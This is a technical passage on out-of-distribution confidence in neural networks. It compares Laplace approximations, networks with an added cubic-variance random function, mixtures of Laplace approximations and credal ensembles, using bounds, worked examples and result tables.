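As in the last-layer bound, λ_min(Σ) is the variance in the direction where the Gaussian is narrowest. The new factor s_min(J), the smallest singular value of J, measures how much the weights can change the slopes in the direction they affect least. If s_min(J) is close to zero, the bound is close to 1 even when the Gaussian is wide.

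Both bounds apply to the approximate confidence, and the exact average can be slightly higher. For example, if the last-layer weights have a mean of length 5 and variance 1 in every direction, the bound is 0.9997. Along a ray whose hidden outputs point along the mean, the exact vote share is Φ(5), or 0.9999997.

The Laplace approximation is attractive because it works on a network that is already trained. Kristiadi and colleagues show that with two classes and the approximation above, it leaves the decision boundary, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. Fitting the last-layer version to a CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds. Predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the original network and 151 seconds for an all-layer version.

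The engineer can lower the limit by assuming a larger prior variance, which widens the Gaussian but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Choosing the variance only to fit familiar data doesn't solve the problem, because such data give little information about how wide the Gaussian needs to be far away. In the scaled-noise tests, the last-layer version nearly reached the ideal on CIFAR-10 but failed on MNIST, which shows how much the limit can vary.

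### Making variance grow faster than the mean

With a Gaussian over the weights, the mean and standard deviation of the logits both grow linearly with distance from the training data, so the predicted class probabilities need not become uniform. In their paper on infinite-feature networks, Kristiadi and colleagues make the standard deviation grow faster than the mean.

They achieve this by adding a random function made of infinitely many ReLUs. Along one input coordinate x, the ReLUs switch on at evenly spaced points c, and each has an independent random weight with mean zero. A ReLU that switches on at c contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)². If there are finitely many of them, x eventually passes every switching point, and the total variance grows like x². If there are infinitely many, new ones keep switching on, and the total is proportional to

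∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

A mirrored set of ReLUs covers negative values, and with several coordinates the method averages their variances. The standard deviation now grows like α^1.5 while the mean grows like α, so their ratio falls towards zero. The table uses a mean slope and standard deviation of 1, and an added variance of 0.1α³:

| Scale α | Confidence, single network | Confidence, Gaussian weights | Confidence with the added variance |
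|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

With Gaussian weights alone, confidence still rises from 0.70 to 0.84 before levelling off, but with the added variance it eventually falls to 0.5. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limit for K classes is 1/K, again using a linearised network and the probit approximation.

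The added function is close to zero near the training data if the inputs are centred and scaled suitably, so it needs no retraining. Each prediction takes one additional pass through the network and some random numbers. To improve detection closer to the data, Kristiadi and colleagues also applied the function to the outputs of hidden layers. They then set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar images it accepted, averaged over five datasets:

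| Method | Trained on MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% |
| With the added function, tuned on familiar data | 3.9% | 29.6% |
| With the added function, also tuned on synthetic noise | 3.6% | 24.2% |

Tuning on noise improved detection but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the gain depended on that tuning.

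The same idea should work for an ordinary deep ensemble. Each member's logits grow at most linearly along a ray, so adding an independent random function whose variance grows cubically with distance would eventually dominate them. The average predicted probability of each class would then tend to 1/K, even if the original members all agreed. This would take many random draws, because far from the data each draw puts almost all its probability on one class, and averaging only five gives a coarse estimate.

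### Mixtures of Laplace approximations

A deep ensemble represents several different solutions but no uncertainty around any of them, while a Laplace approximation represents uncertainty around just one. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, combine the two:

1. Train an ordinary ensemble, or take an existing one.
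2. Freeze every layer of each member except the last, and fit a Gaussian to its last-layer weights using the curvature of the loss.
3. For a new input, compute the mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ of each logit for each member.
4. Replace each logit with mᵢ / √(1 + πvᵢ/8), apply the softmax, and average the results over the members.

They choose one prior variance for all members, using confidence and Brier scores on familiar validation data.

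Their theorem limits confidence far along a ray. For each member and class i, let bᵢ = ‖μᵢ‖ / √(π/8 · λ_min(Σᵢ)), where μᵢ and Σᵢ are the mean and covariance of that class's last-layer weights. If c is the class the mixture predicts, its confidence is at most the average over the members of

1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠c} exp(−(bᵢ + b_c)))

With ten classes, the bound is 0.45 when every b equals 1 and 0.98 when every b equals 3. The bound tends to 1 as the Gaussians narrow and to 1/K as they widen.

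The theorem assumes that the network has no biases and that the probit approximation in step 4 is exact. This approximation ignores correlations between logits, which can make it very inaccurate. Suppose two logits have means 3 and 0, and we add the same random number, with variance 100, to both. The softmax depends only on their difference, so the true confidence is always 0.95, but the approximation gives 0.62. The theorem therefore does not bound the exact average. Still, Eschenhagen and colleagues found that the approximation gave likelihoods competitive with sampling on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

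The bound also doesn't account for disagreement between members, because it is calculated as if they all supported the same class. The added spread lowers confidence most when they do. If five members support the same class and each settles at 0.9 instead of 1, confidence falls from 1 to 0.9. If their votes split three, one and one among three classes, and each member gives 0.9 to the class it votes for and 0.05 to each of the others, confidence falls only from 0.60 to 0.56.

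Eschenhagen and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, using five members for the ensemble and the mixture. All figures are percentages:

| Method | MMC, CIFAR-10 | MMC, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN | MMC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.2 | 77.5 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 90.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1 | 62.8 | 95.4 | 70.7 | 91.3 |
| One Laplace approximation | 94.1 | 60.5 | 93.6 | 64.8 | 90.8 |
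| Mixture | 93.8 | 52.3 | 96.2 | 61.2 | 92.0 |

The mixture's mean confidence was 10.5 percentage points lower than the ensemble's on house numbers, but only 2.3 points lower on familiar photographs. Ranking improved much less, with AUROC rising from 95.4% to 96.2%. A single Laplace approximation was less confident than the ensemble on house numbers but had a lower AUROC, so lower confidence alone does not imply better detection. The mixture's confidence on house numbers was still five times the ideal 10%. House numbers are ordinary images within the pixel range, so these figures do not show the value that confidence approaches along a ray.

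On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the mixture had the best likelihood and calibration at every severity. On ImageNet, it was better calibrated than the ensemble under severe corruption but worse under mild corruption. Eschenhagen and colleagues suggest that the ensemble was already well calibrated under mild corruption, and that the mixture's added spread made it underconfident.

The mixture adds little computation to an ordinary ensemble. Fitting the Gaussians to five CIFAR-10 networks took 156 seconds, and predicting the test set took 4.0 seconds, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary ensemble. Memory use rose from 55 to 58 megabytes. An engineer who already has an ensemble can easily try the mixture, but should measure its calibration on familiar and mildly altered inputs before adopting it.

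### Credal ensembles

Averaging the members' predictions into one distribution hides how far apart they were. A credal ensemble instead reports a set of distributions. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. The prediction is the set of all distributions within those limits.

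Far along a ray, each member's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the limits depend on which classes get votes, not on how many votes each one gets. If four members vote for class A and one for class B, both classes have the interval from 0 to 1, and the same is true if the vote is 99 to one. Adding members can therefore make a credal ensemble more cautious, which is not true of an average. In the earlier case where 10% of seeds dissent, going from five members to ten raises the chance of at least one dissenter from 41% to 65%. Some versions discard outlying predictions to keep the sets from becoming too wide, which would remove this advantage. If the vote is unanimous, the set shrinks to a single, fully confident prediction.

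Wang and colleagues also change how the members train, preparing each one for a different degree of dataset shift. They argue that disagreement between members trained from different random seeds mostly reflects chance in the optimisation. In their method, each member computes the loss on every example in a batch but learns only from the fraction with the highest loss. These high-loss examples may come from groups that are rare in the training data but more common in use. With five members and the default settings, the fractions are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%.

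They report that this method consistently detected unfamiliar inputs better than earlier credal methods and an ordinary deep ensemble did, and was also better at deciding which medical predictions to withhold. It needs no change to the network's architecture, and each step computes gradients for no more examples than ordinary training does.

Training ensemble members on different examples does not guarantee that they disagree in directions that none of the examples cover. In the linear model, leaving out the easy examples does not change the component of the weights orthogonal to the data, so members disagree there no more than in an ordinary ensemble. To get wide intervals far from the data, an engineer would therefore need to combine this training with anchors, prior functions or another source of disagreement in those directions.
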